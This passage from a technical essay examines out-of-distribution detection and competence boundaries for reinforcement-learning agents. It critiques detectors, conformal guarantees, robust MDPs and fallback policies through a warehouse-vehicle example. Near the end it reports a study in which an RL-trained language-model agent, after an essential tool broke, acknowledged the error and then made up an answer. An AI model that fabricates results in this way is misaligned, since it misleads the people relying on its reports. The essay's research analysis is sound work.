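Another of their experiments shows a general problem with prediction-based detectors. In a small grid world, the agent always crossed from left to right through a door, so it had no reason to look at the back of the door. The experimenters then disabled the goal and counted only interactions with the disabled goal as novel. The detector's accuracy was 0.49, partly because it also flagged views around the door that the agent could have seen throughout training. After the agent had trained from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the extra alarms "technically correct" but not always intended.

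In the 2021 vocabulary, the back of the door is in the novelty region. The environment there has not changed, and the error comes from the model's lack of data. Suppose a vehicle's model predicts a stop at 12.5 m and the vehicle stops at 13 m. The error is the same whether someone has polished a familiar floor or the vehicle is braking for the first time in an aisle whose floor was always smooth, but an engineer would respond differently. In the new aisle, more driving practice may be enough. On the polished floor, old experience is misleading, and someone may need to clean the floor or retrain the vehicle.

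Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) name these two situations in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state it encountered too rarely in training. In environment-based OOD execution, the states and actions are familiar, but the transition function differs from the one in training. They want one detector to cover both, and compare two signals: the variance of the agent's estimates of future reward, and the likelihood of the transition given what happened in training. The warehouse examples below are not from the paper.

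| Case | Variance of estimated reward | Likelihood of transition | Correct answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | OOD | An aisle the vehicle has hardly ever entered |
| B | High | High | In distribution | The familiar cell just before that aisle |
| C | Low | Low | OOD | The polished floor of a busy aisle |
| D | Low | High | In distribution | An ordinary step in a busy aisle |

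The correct answer matches the likelihood in every row, which is the reason for preferring likelihood to variance. But Prashant and colleagues arrive at the correct answers by argument, and their argument for case B has a gap. They hold that B can arise only when uncertainty about later states spreads back to the present one. Yet if an unexplored aisle has an ordinary floor, a learned model may predict every step in it correctly while the reward estimates vary widely. The detector would then assign case B, even though the vehicle lacks experience in that aisle. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* also notes that transition models can fail to detect an agent in unfamiliar territory if each step remains predictable.

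Prashant and colleagues also use case C for two situations, a changed environment and states where the outcome is highly random. A C result alone therefore does not show that the dynamics have changed.

Disagreement within an ensemble offers a more direct way to tell missing data from changed dynamics. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats high disagreement as a sign that a model is extrapolating beyond its training data. Combined with the prediction error, it suggests a diagnosis:

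| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Familiar conditions, or a shared extrapolation that is correct | Missing data, though some predictions are correct |
| High error | Changed dynamics, or a shared mistake | Missing data, possibly with changed dynamics as well |

Disagreement depends only on the current state and action, because the networks make their predictions before the next state is known. On the polished floor, the networks should all predict a stop at 12.5 m, as they did on the dry floor. The polish can affect disagreement only later, if the longer slide takes the vehicle into unfamiliar states.

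The 2026 comparison supports this account. The experimenters multiplied every change of state by a constant factor, which alters the dynamics throughout the environment. In LunarLander, the AUROC was 0.536 for disagreement and 0.790 for PEDM's prediction error. In Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the scores were 0.587 and 0.948. In both environments, high error with little extra disagreement would have correctly suggested that the dynamics had changed. In a version of Breakout, disagreement scored higher than PEDM, at 0.843 to 0.727. The states themselves had probably become unfamiliar in Breakout, since the Mahalanobis distance, which uses only states, scored 0.835 there and about 0.54 in the other two environments.

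In the results from Haider and colleagues, the variance of the predictions was at chance on CartPole and Reacher. They suspect that the networks made similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states. Another explanation is that many of those states were familiar and the networks were right to agree about them, since their predictions were accurate for the training environment. The variance is also not a pure measure of disagreement. For $B$ networks and one component of the state, it is approximately

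$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sigma_b^2 + \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\mu_b - \bar{\mu})^2.$$

The first term is the average randomness that the networks predict, and only the second measures their disagreement about the mean. On a worn patch that the vehicle has crossed a thousand times, the first term can be large while the second is close to zero.

The main weakness of the diagnosis is that the networks can make the same mistakes. Five networks with the same design and overlapping data may all apply the pattern they learned from the dry floor to an unexplored aisle with a smooth floor. Their agreement and large error would then suggest that the floor had changed, although it was always smooth. High disagreement doesn't rule out a change either, because somebody may have polished the unexplored aisle. Disagreement is therefore better evidence of missing data than agreement is of changed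 dynamics.

Repeated measurements help to distinguish a changed floor from bad luck. Slips on the worn patch are occasional, but the longer stopping distance on the polished floor recurs on every pass. A cumulative sum exploits this by adding up excess errors:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the current error, $\nu$ its normal average and $k$ an allowance for small deviations. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies such a test to an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Its normal average follows recent errors, so the test responds to abrupt changes but not to slow drift from learning. For the same reason, it could miss a brake that wears out gradually.

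Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, show that the size of an error can mislead even when data are plentiful. The total error combines the effect of a fault with the model's own bias, and the two can partly cancel. A weakened motor also produces smaller movements, which are easier to predict, so the error can fall after the fault. Their remedy uses the direction of the error:

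$$r_t \approx J_t \delta + \varepsilon_t$$

The prediction error $r_t$ is a vector, and $\delta$ is the unknown size of a suspected fault, such as a rotation of every command. The matrix $J_t$ gives the direction in which that fault would move the outcome, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's own error. On a real robot arm, the method found an offset in the base joint that the joint's sensors did not register. Correcting for it reduced the reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The method needs a list of possible faults in advance and covers only faults in how the robot carries out commands.

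### A definition based on the expected next state

Prashant and colleagues begin with a simple definition: a transition is OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Writing $T_t$ and $T_d$ for the transition functions in training and deployment, and $\Pi$ for the policy, they express this as

$$\mathbb{P}\left(T_t(s_2 \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1)) \ne T_d(s_2 \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1))\right) > \delta,$$

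where $\delta$ is a tolerance. They then replace it, because a highly random transition would count as in distribution if it were equally random in both environments. They want the detector to flag such transitions as well. The new condition is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t(s \mid s_1, \Pi(s_1))}[s] \ne s_2\right) > \delta.$$

It compares the state that actually follows, $s_2$, with the average next state in training.

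Suppose a vehicle at position 1 drives onto a turntable that moves it to position 0 or position 2 with equal probability. The average next position is 1, where the turntable never leaves it. The next state therefore differs from the average with probability 1, and every use of the turntable is OOD for any $\delta$ below 1, even after a million practice runs in the same warehouse. Now suppose the turntable jams and always leaves the vehicle at position 1. The next state then differs from that average with probability 0, so the condition classifies the jam as in distribution. If the aim is to find changes from training, the definition gives the wrong answer in both cases.

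The same failure occurs in any system whose stopping point has a continuous random spread, because the chance of hitting the average exactly is zero and every stop is therefore OOD. For discrete states without a numerical order, Prashant and colleagues allow the most frequent next state to replace the average. This avoids impossible averages but can still classify ordinary random outcomes as OOD. On the worn patch, the vehicle slips with probability 0.1, so the most frequent outcome is no slip. The patch is therefore OOD at $\delta = 0.05$ and in distribution at $\delta = 0.2$, although nothing about it has changed.

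Their first condition handles the turntable correctly, since the probabilities match before the jam and differ after it. But it has the opposite fault of counting even a tiny change in probability as a difference. A better version would require a minimum distance between the two distributions and record randomness separately as a property of the task.

PEDM can also miss the jam. A normal distribution fitted to outcomes at 0 and 2 has its peak at 1, so some of the 1,000 draws will be very close to 1 and the score will be low. A model that can represent two peaks would avoid this. The detector that Prashant and colleagues built might avoid it too, because it does not compute the average used in their definition.

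### What the conformal guarantee covers

That detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses the next state $s_2$ into a short code and reconstructs it from the code and the current state $s_1$. The reconstruction error should be small for pairs $(s_1, s_2)$ that were frequent in training and large for unusual pairs, although Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders can reconstruct abnormal inputs too well.

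Prashant and colleagues tested it in 2,000 episodes for each of four simulated tasks. Half of the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had disturbed actions, and a quarter had random physical constants, such as gravity. Its AUROC, averaged over both kinds of alteration, ranged from 0.733 to 0.814 and was higher than that of PEDM or DEXTER in every task. But DEXTER did better in three of the four tasks when only disturbed actions were counted. Some random constants may have fallen close to their training values, which would make those episodes nearly impossible to detect.

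For state-based OOD, the detector's AUROC was between 0.771 and 0.936. The test compared frequently visited states, whose outcomes were predictable, with rarely visited states, whose outcomes were random. Since rarity and randomness varied together, the result does not show which of them the detector responded to.

The paper's main claim is a guaranteed detection rate, based on conformal prediction. The standard method takes scores from normal data, called calibration scores, and sets the threshold so that a new normal score rarely exceeds it. For example, with 99 calibration scores, the alarm might sound when a new score is higher than the 95th smallest. If all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new score has a 5 per cent chance of being among the five highest and causing a false alarm, however good the model is.

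We can't infer from this how often the alarm will sound on a polished floor, because none of the calibration scores were collected on one. A model that gave random scores would have the same false-alarm rate and would detect only 5 per cent of faults. The detection rate depends on how much faults differ from normal data, so normal data alone cannot guarantee it.

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a true-positive rate of $1 - \delta$. They sort the normal reconstruction errors from smallest to largest, take the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list as the threshold, and raise an alarm if none of the five new errors is below it. With $\delta = 0.05$, about 95 per cent of normal errors are above the threshold, so on average 0.25 of the five errors for a normal transition fall below it. The chance that at least one does is therefore at most 25 per cent, and the detector would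 raise an alarm on at least 75 per cent of normal transitions, possibly as many as 95 per cent. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the false-positive rate is high and use the ensemble to reduce it.

Even then, the detection rate is not guaranteed. A single autoencoder would reach 95 per cent if faults produced errors at least as large as those from normal transitions, but this assumption can fail, as with the weakened motor. With five autoencoders, the same assumption supports a rate of only 75 per cent, because one small error is enough to cancel the alarm.

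The mistake probably arose because the meaning of the score changed. In the paper's general account of conformal prediction, a high score indicates a good match, and the method rejects the lowest fraction $\delta$ of scores. A high reconstruction error indicates a poor match, so the threshold should move to the $1 - \delta$ quantile. That would limit the false-alarm rate of a single autoencoder to about $\delta$ if the data were exchangeable. The mistake does not affect the AUROC results, because they summarise performance over all thresholds.

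Steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, however, because each depends on the steps before it. If a vehicle's movements are harder to predict while it accelerates away from the dock, a threshold based on whole trips will raise false alarms on more than 5 per cent of steps near the dock and on fewer later. False alarms also tend to cluster, so a long-run rate of 5 per cent could mean five scattered alarms in every 100 steps, or one trip in 20 with an alarm at every step.

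The 2026 comparison found such drift by labelling the later part of each fault-free episode as abnormal. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM, assigned scores that distinguished the later part from the earlier one, although the parts differed only in how much time had passed.

Whole trips can be exchangeable even though their steps are not, provided that each trip starts independently under the same conditions and the policy stays the same. An operator could record the highest score from each of 19 normal trips and sound an alarm whenever a score on a new trip exceeds all 19. Another normal trip would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm over its whole length. However, the sample is much smaller, with one score per trip instead of hundreds, and the operator has to record new trips whenever the policy changes.

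## Defining the boundary by what the agent can handle

A well-calibrated detector can show that the vehicle now slides further when it brakes, but not whether the extra distance matters. Stopping at 13 m instead of 12.5 m is harmless if the next shelf is at 15 m, but if the shelf is at 12.8 m, the vehicle hits it. Some researchers therefore want the boundary to separate situations the policy handles from those it doesn't, regardless of how new they are.

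In Fraunhofer's cube-stacking example, a detector that works from images would flag both the bigger cube and the sphere, but the agent fails only with the sphere. The operator needs to know which situations the agent can handle, and novelty detection only identifies which ones are familiar to it.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the same case for supervised learning in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. Comparing monitors by how well they spotted unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes this boundary as the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. The scope and the training distribution only partly overlap, because a model can be right about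 unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

A comparable definition for an agent with policy $\pi$, reconstructed here, is

$$C_\pi = \{e : \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \pi, e) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $e$ is a situation, including the starting state, the sensors and the dynamics, and $\epsilon$ is the failure rate that the operator tolerates. Someone has to choose $\epsilon$ and decide what counts as a failure. Like the visited set, $C_\pi$ depends on the policy, so retraining the vehicle can move the boundary.

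### Specifying what the agent has to handle

The designers can write the requirement as an operational design domain. For the vehicle, it might cover dry and damp floors, loads of up to 200 kg and aisles without people. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which applies guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, treats monitoring of such a domain as checking whether an input plausibly comes from the operational environment.

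The design domain is a requirement and may not match $C_\pi$. The vehicle may cope well on a dusty floor that the domain excludes, and it may hit a shelf in a damp corner that the domain includes. Engineers lose little by leaving the dusty floor out. The failure in the damp corner is a defect, so they have to retrain the vehicle or shrink the domain.

A robust MDP states the requirement mathematically. It replaces the single transition function $P$ with a set of possible ones, $\mathcal{P}$, called the uncertainty set. The aim is the policy with the best worst-case return:

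$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P),$$

where $J(\pi, P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the model to work published in 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

Suppose the vehicle can cross the worn patch at full speed, cross it slowly or take a detour. Let the expected returns be $90 - 100p$, $80 - 20p$ and 75, where $p$ is the probability of a slip. The designers allow $p$ to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

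| Plan | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Slow crossing | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| Detour | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

At the usual slip probability of 0.1, full speed is best. Over the whole permitted range of slip probabilities, the worst-case return is 70 for full speed, 76 for crossing slowly and 75 for the detour, so the robust policy is to cross slowly. If the real slip probability is 0.3, which is outside that range, crossing slowly returns 74, which is below the guaranteed 76 and slightly worse than the detour.

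The uncertainty set does not determine whether the vehicle can handle $p = 0.3$. If the operator needs a return of at least 70, the slow crossing is good enough up to $p = 0.5$, far beyond the set's upper limit of 0.2. This is luck, because the optimisation considered no values above that limit. Another policy with the same guarantee could fail badly at $p = 0.21$.

Robustness also reduces performance under normal conditions, in this example by 2 points at the usual slip rate. An experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) found that a robust policy raised the worst-case return from 31.51 to 38.69, but the paper notes that it may have done so by giving up performance under other possible dynamics.

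Part of a robust policy's excess caution comes from a common simplification called rectangularity, which lets the worst case be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this allows the problem to be solved efficiently by dynamic programming. But suppose soft tyres make the warehouse vehicle drift in corners and hard tyres make it skid when braking. The tyres can't be soft and hard at once, but a rectangular set allows soft tyres in every corner and hard ones at every stop, so the policy prepares for a combination that can't occur.

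The designers also have to choose how large to make the set, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the right size is often unclear. If the designers extend the range of $p$ to 0.5, the worst cases become 40, 70 and 75, and the vehicle always takes the detour, even on days when the patch is dry.

### What "unknown" can mean

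In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues give several definitions of an unknown situation. The most conservative is based on which states, transitions or whole episodes the agent has visited. They find it perhaps the most appealing for safety, because it permits strict guarantees about behaviour that engineers have already seen. These guarantees rely on the paper's assumption that the environment is deterministic. If a vehicle's wheels sometimes slip, repeating a familiar action in a familiar state may still produce a different result.

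The other definitions allow for generalisation by counting sufficiently similar situations as known. They differ in what has to be similar.

| Basis | Situations are similar if | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | Their state vectors are close | Ignores the order of events |
| Trajectories | Their states and actions are close at each step | A nearby path of a different shape can count as more similar than a distant path of the same shape |
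| Process | The data fit a model of the training MDP | Approximating every part of the MDP from interaction is usually infeasible |
| Context | They share the same process and differ in parameters such as friction | Does not specifically capture meaning |
| Semantics | They have the same meaning, such as the same kinds of object | No universal measure exists |
| Reward or value | They lead to similar future rewards | The agent usually receives no rewards after deployment |
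| Task | The agent has to do the same thing | Picking up a box and throwing it involve different states in the same environment |

Similarity in reward or task comes closest to measuring competence, but neither is equivalent to it. Two situations in which an autonomous vehicle is certain to crash have similar future rewards, but the vehicle shouldn't be allowed to drive in either. A competence boundary should include only situations where the expected return is high enough, regardless of how similar that return is to the return in other situations.

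### Harmless and harmful changes in the robot-arm experiment

Haider and colleagues then tested how well detectors based on familiarity predict harm. They froze the policy of the simulated robot arm, recorded 100 normal episodes for the detectors, and ran 100 episodes in each of five altered environments. In these environments, the box was either twice as large in each dimension, 20 times heavier, replaced by a sphere, placed near the edge of the table, or moving sideways at 0.25 m/s. They defined a critical event as the object falling to the floor, or falling more than 10 cm onto the table.

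For each critical event, they replayed the episode from the same starting conditions and switched to a fallback that held the arm still. They moved the switch earlier, one step at a time, until the event no longer happened.

| Environment | Successes | Episodes with a critical event | Preventable by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 0 | – |
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 |
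| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 |

In these results, the boundary of $C_\pi$ depends heavily on how failure is defined. The larger box is the worst case for the task, but the moving box is the worst for safety. With the heavier box, 18 episodes failed but 30 had a critical event, so in at least 12 the arm dropped the box and still delivered it. Those episodes would be inside $C_\pi$ only if the operator counted deliveries rather than falls.

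The experiment compared three detectors. The first measured the distance from the current state to recorded states, the second used a recurrent network to predict several steps ahead, and the third was PEDM, the ensemble that scores each transition. When every step in an altered environment counted as abnormal, they performed almost equally well, with average AUROC scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

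The detectors' scores diverged when an alarm had to come early enough for the fallback to work. The average warning the fallback needed ranged from 9.9 steps for the box near the edge to 20.2 for the moving box. Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that 99 per cent of normal validation data passed. For each detector, the table gives the percentage of episodes with a critical event that had a timely alarm, then the percentage of episodes without a critical event that had a false alarm.

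| Environment | State distance | Multi-step prediction | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 83 / 100 | 94 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| Heavier box | 10 / 40 | 13 / 54 | 43 / 56 |
| Sphere | 58 / 97 | 69 / 97 | 81 / 98 |
| Box near the edge | 92 / 86 | 67 / 70 | 75 / 52 |
| Moving box | 18 / 100 | 32 / 100 | 29 / 100 |
| Average | 52 / 85 | 55 / 84 | 65 / 81 |

For the sphere, the state-distance detector had almost the same AUROC as PEDM (0.97 against 0.98), but it raised many of its alarms after the fall. It did best with the box near the edge, where a single unusual position is enough to detect the change. A box's weight can be detected only when the arm tries to lift it, which favours a detector that models the dynamics.

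Some of the detection rates are low because of the fallback's limits. The percentages match fractions of all critical events, including those that the fallback could not have prevented. For the moving box, even a perfect detector would have scored only 27 out of 68, or 40 per cent. The percentages imply that PEDM gave a timely alarm for about 122 of the 151 preventable events in the five environments, or 81 per cent.

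By the same conversion, PEDM raised a false alarm in about 227 of the 302 altered episodes without a critical event. With the heavier box, it was more likely to raise an alarm during a harmless episode than to raise one in time during a dangerous episode. This comparison is slightly unfair, because an alarm in a harmless episode counts whenever it comes. Under the earlier labelling, all of these false alarms were correct, because the environment had changed.

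Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is "overly sensitive" but "not very specific", and that it does not accurately show whether a new situation is a threat. Their evidence supports this for detectors of unfamiliarity in one simulated task. They did not test a detector based on reward, value or the task, so their experiment does not show whether a direct estimate of competence would do better.

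The detectors' published rates also leave out false alarms in the original task. If 1 per cent of normal steps exceed the threshold and an episode lasts about 50 steps, as the rewards suggest, up to 40 per cent of normal episodes would contain an alarm if the alarms were independent. The printed rule also wrongly labels a step as familiar when its similarity is below the threshold, so anyone rebuilding the detectors would need to reverse it.

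### From a design domain to a fallback

Haider and colleagues place the detector within a longer safety process. They draw on ISO 21448, a standard that covers harm from a system's limitations even when no component has failed. Applied to the warehouse vehicle, their sequence might look like this:

1. Define the operational design domain, for example dry and damp floors with no people in the aisles.
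2. Work out how unknown events could show themselves. Engineers can't list events that nobody has thought of, but they can ask whether a surprise would appear in a single reading, in the result of an action or only over a whole trip.
3. Choose a detector that suits those kinds of surprise.
4. Set the alarm threshold, which can be strict or permissive depending on the application.
5. Choose a fallback policy that takes over after an alarm, such as stopping.

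In the safety argument, confidence that the engineers understand the context depends on the design domain and their account of possible unknowns. Evidence that the detector works depends on whether it suits those unknowns. The claim that the whole system prevents accidents depends on both the threshold and the fallback, because an early alarm does not help if stopping makes the situation worse.

None of the five steps measures what the policy can do in unfamiliar conditions. The detector is meant to keep the agent in situations comparable to training, so the process still uses familiarity as a proxy for competence.

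Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should assess the competence of the whole robot, not just its learned parts. They distinguish distributional shift, which is a difference between training and test data, from functional uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a particular model will be right. A model can be unreliable on rare inputs even when the two distributions are identical. A model's "domain of competence" also depends on what the robot uses it for. A delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away will probably be unharmed, but one that misses a nearby tree may crash. An error rate for the camera software alone would count both mistakes equally.

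In their view, the fallback needs as much scrutiny as the model. A robot has to do something even after an alarm, and a drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable might come down on a busy road. In the moving box example, holding the arm still prevented only 27 of the 68 critical events, probably because the box kept moving anyway. A fallback that caught the box might have prevented more with the same policy and detector.

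Sinha and colleagues add that a robot can influence how far it strays from its training data. If engineers collected that data with a slow, cautious policy and the drone then flies aggressively, its own behaviour causes the shift. The warehouse vehicle could likewise slow down in an aisle for which it has little data. How well it handled the aisle would depend on both its speed and the floor.

### Better results from a different training environment

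An agent trained elsewhere sometimes beats one trained in the test environment, so unfamiliarity does not always mean incompetence. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) report such cases in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics better indoors, without wind, before playing a match outside.

Researchers rebuilt PacMan, Pong and Breakout so that they could calculate every transition probability. They then added random noise to the probabilities, so that moves that were impossible in the original game could occasionally happen. One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the original, and both then played the noisy game. In several cases, the agents trained in the original game scored higher. The same happened in some tests with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that could teleport. The study covered 60 game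 variants, with results averaged over 500 agents that each trained for 1,000 episodes.

Under a definition based on transitions, only the winning agents had left their training domain. No policy can outperform the noisy game's optimal policy in that game, so the agents trained with noise must have fallen short of it, presumably because noise made it harder to learn from a limited number of episodes. Robust MDPs address a different problem, in which the agent is given the possible dynamics and does not have to discover them.

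Bono and colleagues tried to explain the results by comparing the state-action pairs that the agents had tried. Where training in the noisy game gave better results, the sets of pairs explored by the two groups differed more. Similarly, a tennis player who never faces a smash indoors won't learn to return one. The correlations between this difference and the gap in reward were modest, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Bono and colleagues report both as positive, although their definition of the gap (noise-free minus noisy) implies that they should be negative.

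The evidence comes from small games and mainly from agents that store their estimates in a table, so it may not apply to robots with neural networks. It also compares two agents with each other. In PacMan, both scored lower when there was more noise, so the agents trained without noise still did worse outside their training domain, but they had learned enough to outscore the other agents.

### Estimating competence before a failure

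An operator who accepts $C_\pi$ as the boundary needs to know which side of it the vehicle is on before the vehicle crashes. Many agents already contain a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from the current state, and a low estimate could serve as an alarm.

But the critic was trained on returns from the training environment. Suppose it estimates a return of 85 when the vehicle is 12 m along an aisle at 1 m/s. On the polished floor its input is identical, so its estimate is still 85, even if the vehicle is about to slide into a shelf and get a return of 20. The estimate may have been accurate for the training environment, but it isn't an estimate of the return in the new one, and the state alone doesn't distinguish the two environments.

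Unfamiliar states cause a further problem because the value estimate there may be wrong for any environment. *FAR* (2026) describes a method for robots that retry after a failed attempt. It reports that failure states are often unlike the training data and that a standard critic tends to overestimate their value. The method therefore learns values mainly from actions that its data support, and treats a sharp fall in value as a sign that an action is causing failure. This helps a robot work out what went wrong and try again, but there may be no acceptable second attempt if the failure is a collision with a person.

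Caution about actions may also not be enough when the state is new. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) studies states that combine familiar elements in ways absent from training, and calls value predictions for these states "highly unreliable". In a simulated roundabout, it tested conservative Q-learning, which is designed to avoid overestimating actions that the data do not cover. The critic gave similar values to familiar and unfamiliar combinations, so a threshold on those values would have done little to separate them.

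Other researchers look for indirect signs of failure. For policies that learned by imitating demonstrations, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines the novelty of recent observations with the uncertainty of the robot's actions. It measures uncertainty by entropy because variance can mislead. If the demonstrators passed an obstacle on both the left and the right, the possible actions vary widely even though either would work. The predictor needs only a few successful runs for training and calibration, which helps when failures are expensive. But without examples of failure, it has to infer danger from novelty and uncertainty, so it could miss a mistake that a policy makes confidently in a situation that looks familiar.

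*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* instead proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its output normally relies. This could catch a confident answer based on the wrong parts of an image. It would not help on the polished floor, where the vehicle represents its position correctly and the error lies in what happens next.

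Reinforcement learning now also trains agents based on language models to use tools and complete tasks over many steps. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one text environment and tested them in four others. The average gain in the unseen environments was only 3.3 to 3.4 points, and individual results varied widely. On a simulated shopping site, one model's score rose from 28.59 to 47.07 after training on a search task but fell to 10.25 after training in a grid world that listed the available actions at each step. Neither training run included the shopping site, so its novelty alone could not have predicted which agent would cope. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found that when an essential tool broke and no alternative existed, their agent trained by reinforcement learning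 often acknowledged the error and then made up an answer. They suspect that its rewards had taught it that every task has a solution.

The most direct way to estimate competence is to test the policy under altered conditions before deployment. But engineers have to know what to alter, and success with one kind of change is weak evidence about another, since the rankings reversed between a shifted view and moving obstacles. They also need many trials. The robot arm had no critical events in 100 normal episodes, but a policy with a true critical-event rate of 3 per cent would also have none in 100 episodes about one time in 20.

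### Treating everything new as dangerous

Given these difficulties, a safety engineer may return to the rule that everything new is dangerous, which Fraunhofer considers limiting. Under this rule, anyone who wants the agent to act in new conditions must first show that it is safe, as most safety engineers would require. The rule also avoids relying on a critic's estimates where they are least reliable.

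In the robot-arm experiment, a perfect novelty detector that held the arm still from the first step of all 500 altered episodes would give up 285 successful deliveries and prevent at most 151 of the 198 episodes with a critical event. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if preventing a critical event is worth more than about 1.9 deliveries. That is clearly so when a person could be hurt, but doubtful when the only risk is to a box of packing foam. The five changes were also severe. Most new things in a working warehouse are probably harmless, such as a poster on a wall, so the rule would give up many more deliveries for each accident it prevented.

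The rule is also less cautious than it sounds. It lets the agent act in every familiar situation, even where it learned badly. If "new" refers only to states, it also lets the agent act on a newly polished floor, where the same actions may have different effects. The rule also depends on the fallback being safe in conditions that nobody has tried, but stopping in an aisle may block an emergency exit.

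The two approaches can work together if engineers treat new conditions as dangerous by default and use tests to make exceptions. Before polishing the whole warehouse, the operator could polish one closed aisle and send the vehicle down it 300 times. If it never hit anything, a collision rate of 1 per cent or more would be unlikely, since such a vehicle would complete all 300 trips without a collision only about 5 per cent of the time, at most. The operator could then add polished floors to the design domain, at least for the loads and speeds tested. An oil spill would remain outside the domain because the operator had not planned a test for it.

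## Cases on which the definitions disagree

Sending the vehicle down a polished aisle 300 times shows whether it can cope there, but not whether the polished floor was out of distribution to begin with, which depends on the definition. The five positions define the boundary by visited states, terms from supervised learning, the component that changed, transitions, or competence. They lead to different answers in six cases from the warehouse.

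How the definitions classify some cases depends on how the designer models the task, so the comparison needs fixed conventions. The state is the vehicle's position and speed, not the shelf layout, floor colour or delivery goal. The policy is frozen and receives a position reading and a camera image. The supervised learning terms follow Nasvytis and colleagues. A vehicle counts as competent if its average return is at least 70.

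In the wet-floor case, a spill on the worn patch raises the slip probability from 0.1 to 0.3. In the new-goal case, the operator moves the delivery point from one familiar cell to another without telling the vehicle. "Silent" means a definition gives no answer, and "needs a test" means it has an answer that nobody knows yet.

| Case | Visited states | Supervised-learning terms | Changed component | Transitions | Competence |
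|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable aisle, never visited | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Needs a test |
| Aisle opened after training | Outside | Outside (semantic) | Outside (transition dynamics) | Outside at the entrance, silent beyond it | Needs a test |
| Wet floor | Inside | Outside (semantic) | Outside (transition dynamics) | Outside | Outside at full speed |
| Smeared camera | Inside | Outside (sensory) | Outside (observation mechanism) | Inside | Needs a test |
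| Repainted floor that the policy ignores | Inside | Outside (sensory) | Outside (observation mechanism) | Inside | Inside |
| New delivery goal | Inside | Silent | Outside (reward mechanism) | Inside | Outside |

Every case has different verdicts in at least two of the five columns. A dispute over a case is about facts if complete records of the training and exact knowledge of the new conditions would end it. Otherwise, it is about words, and stating a definition settles it.

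### The opened aisle and the wet floor

The definitions come closest to agreeing on the opened aisle. Driving north from the cell just south of the shelf now has a different result, so that step is outside by the transition criterion. The criterion cannot be applied further in, because no vehicle could stand under the shelf during training and there are no training transition probabilities for those cells. A simulator that could place a vehicle there would supply those probabilities, and an ordinary floor would then be inside.

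Wibowo and colleagues' convention for fixed layouts changes the label in the table from transition dynamics to initial-state distribution, but it usually doesn't change whether a case counts as a shift. An exception is a vehicle that never drives towards the opening. If the state is only position and speed, none of this vehicle's steps have changed, so there is no shift. If the state includes a map, the map differs at every step, so there is a shift even though the vehicle behaves as before.

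The visited-state definition fails most clearly on the wet floor. Recording whole transitions $(s, a, s')$ helped with the polished floor but does not help here, because the wet floor changes only how often the vehicle slips. Both outcomes are already in the log, since the vehicle slipped about 100 times and kept its grip about 900 times in a thousand training passes.

Under the competence definition, whether the patch is inside the boundary depends on the policy. In the earlier example, a vehicle trained at the usual slip rate crosses the patch at full speed, and its expected return falls from 80 to 60, below the required 70. If a vehicle crosses the same water slowly, its expected return falls only from 78 to 74, so the patch is inside the boundary.

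### Reachable states that the agent never visited

Three of the sources describe the unvisited aisle differently. Haider and colleagues place it in the novelty region of their 2021 scheme. Prashant and colleagues classify a state as state-based OOD if the agent encountered it too rarely in training. Wibowo and colleagues use the term "coverage gap" for the difference between a dataset and the states that a learned policy visits, and this gap is a consequence of learning rather than a shift.

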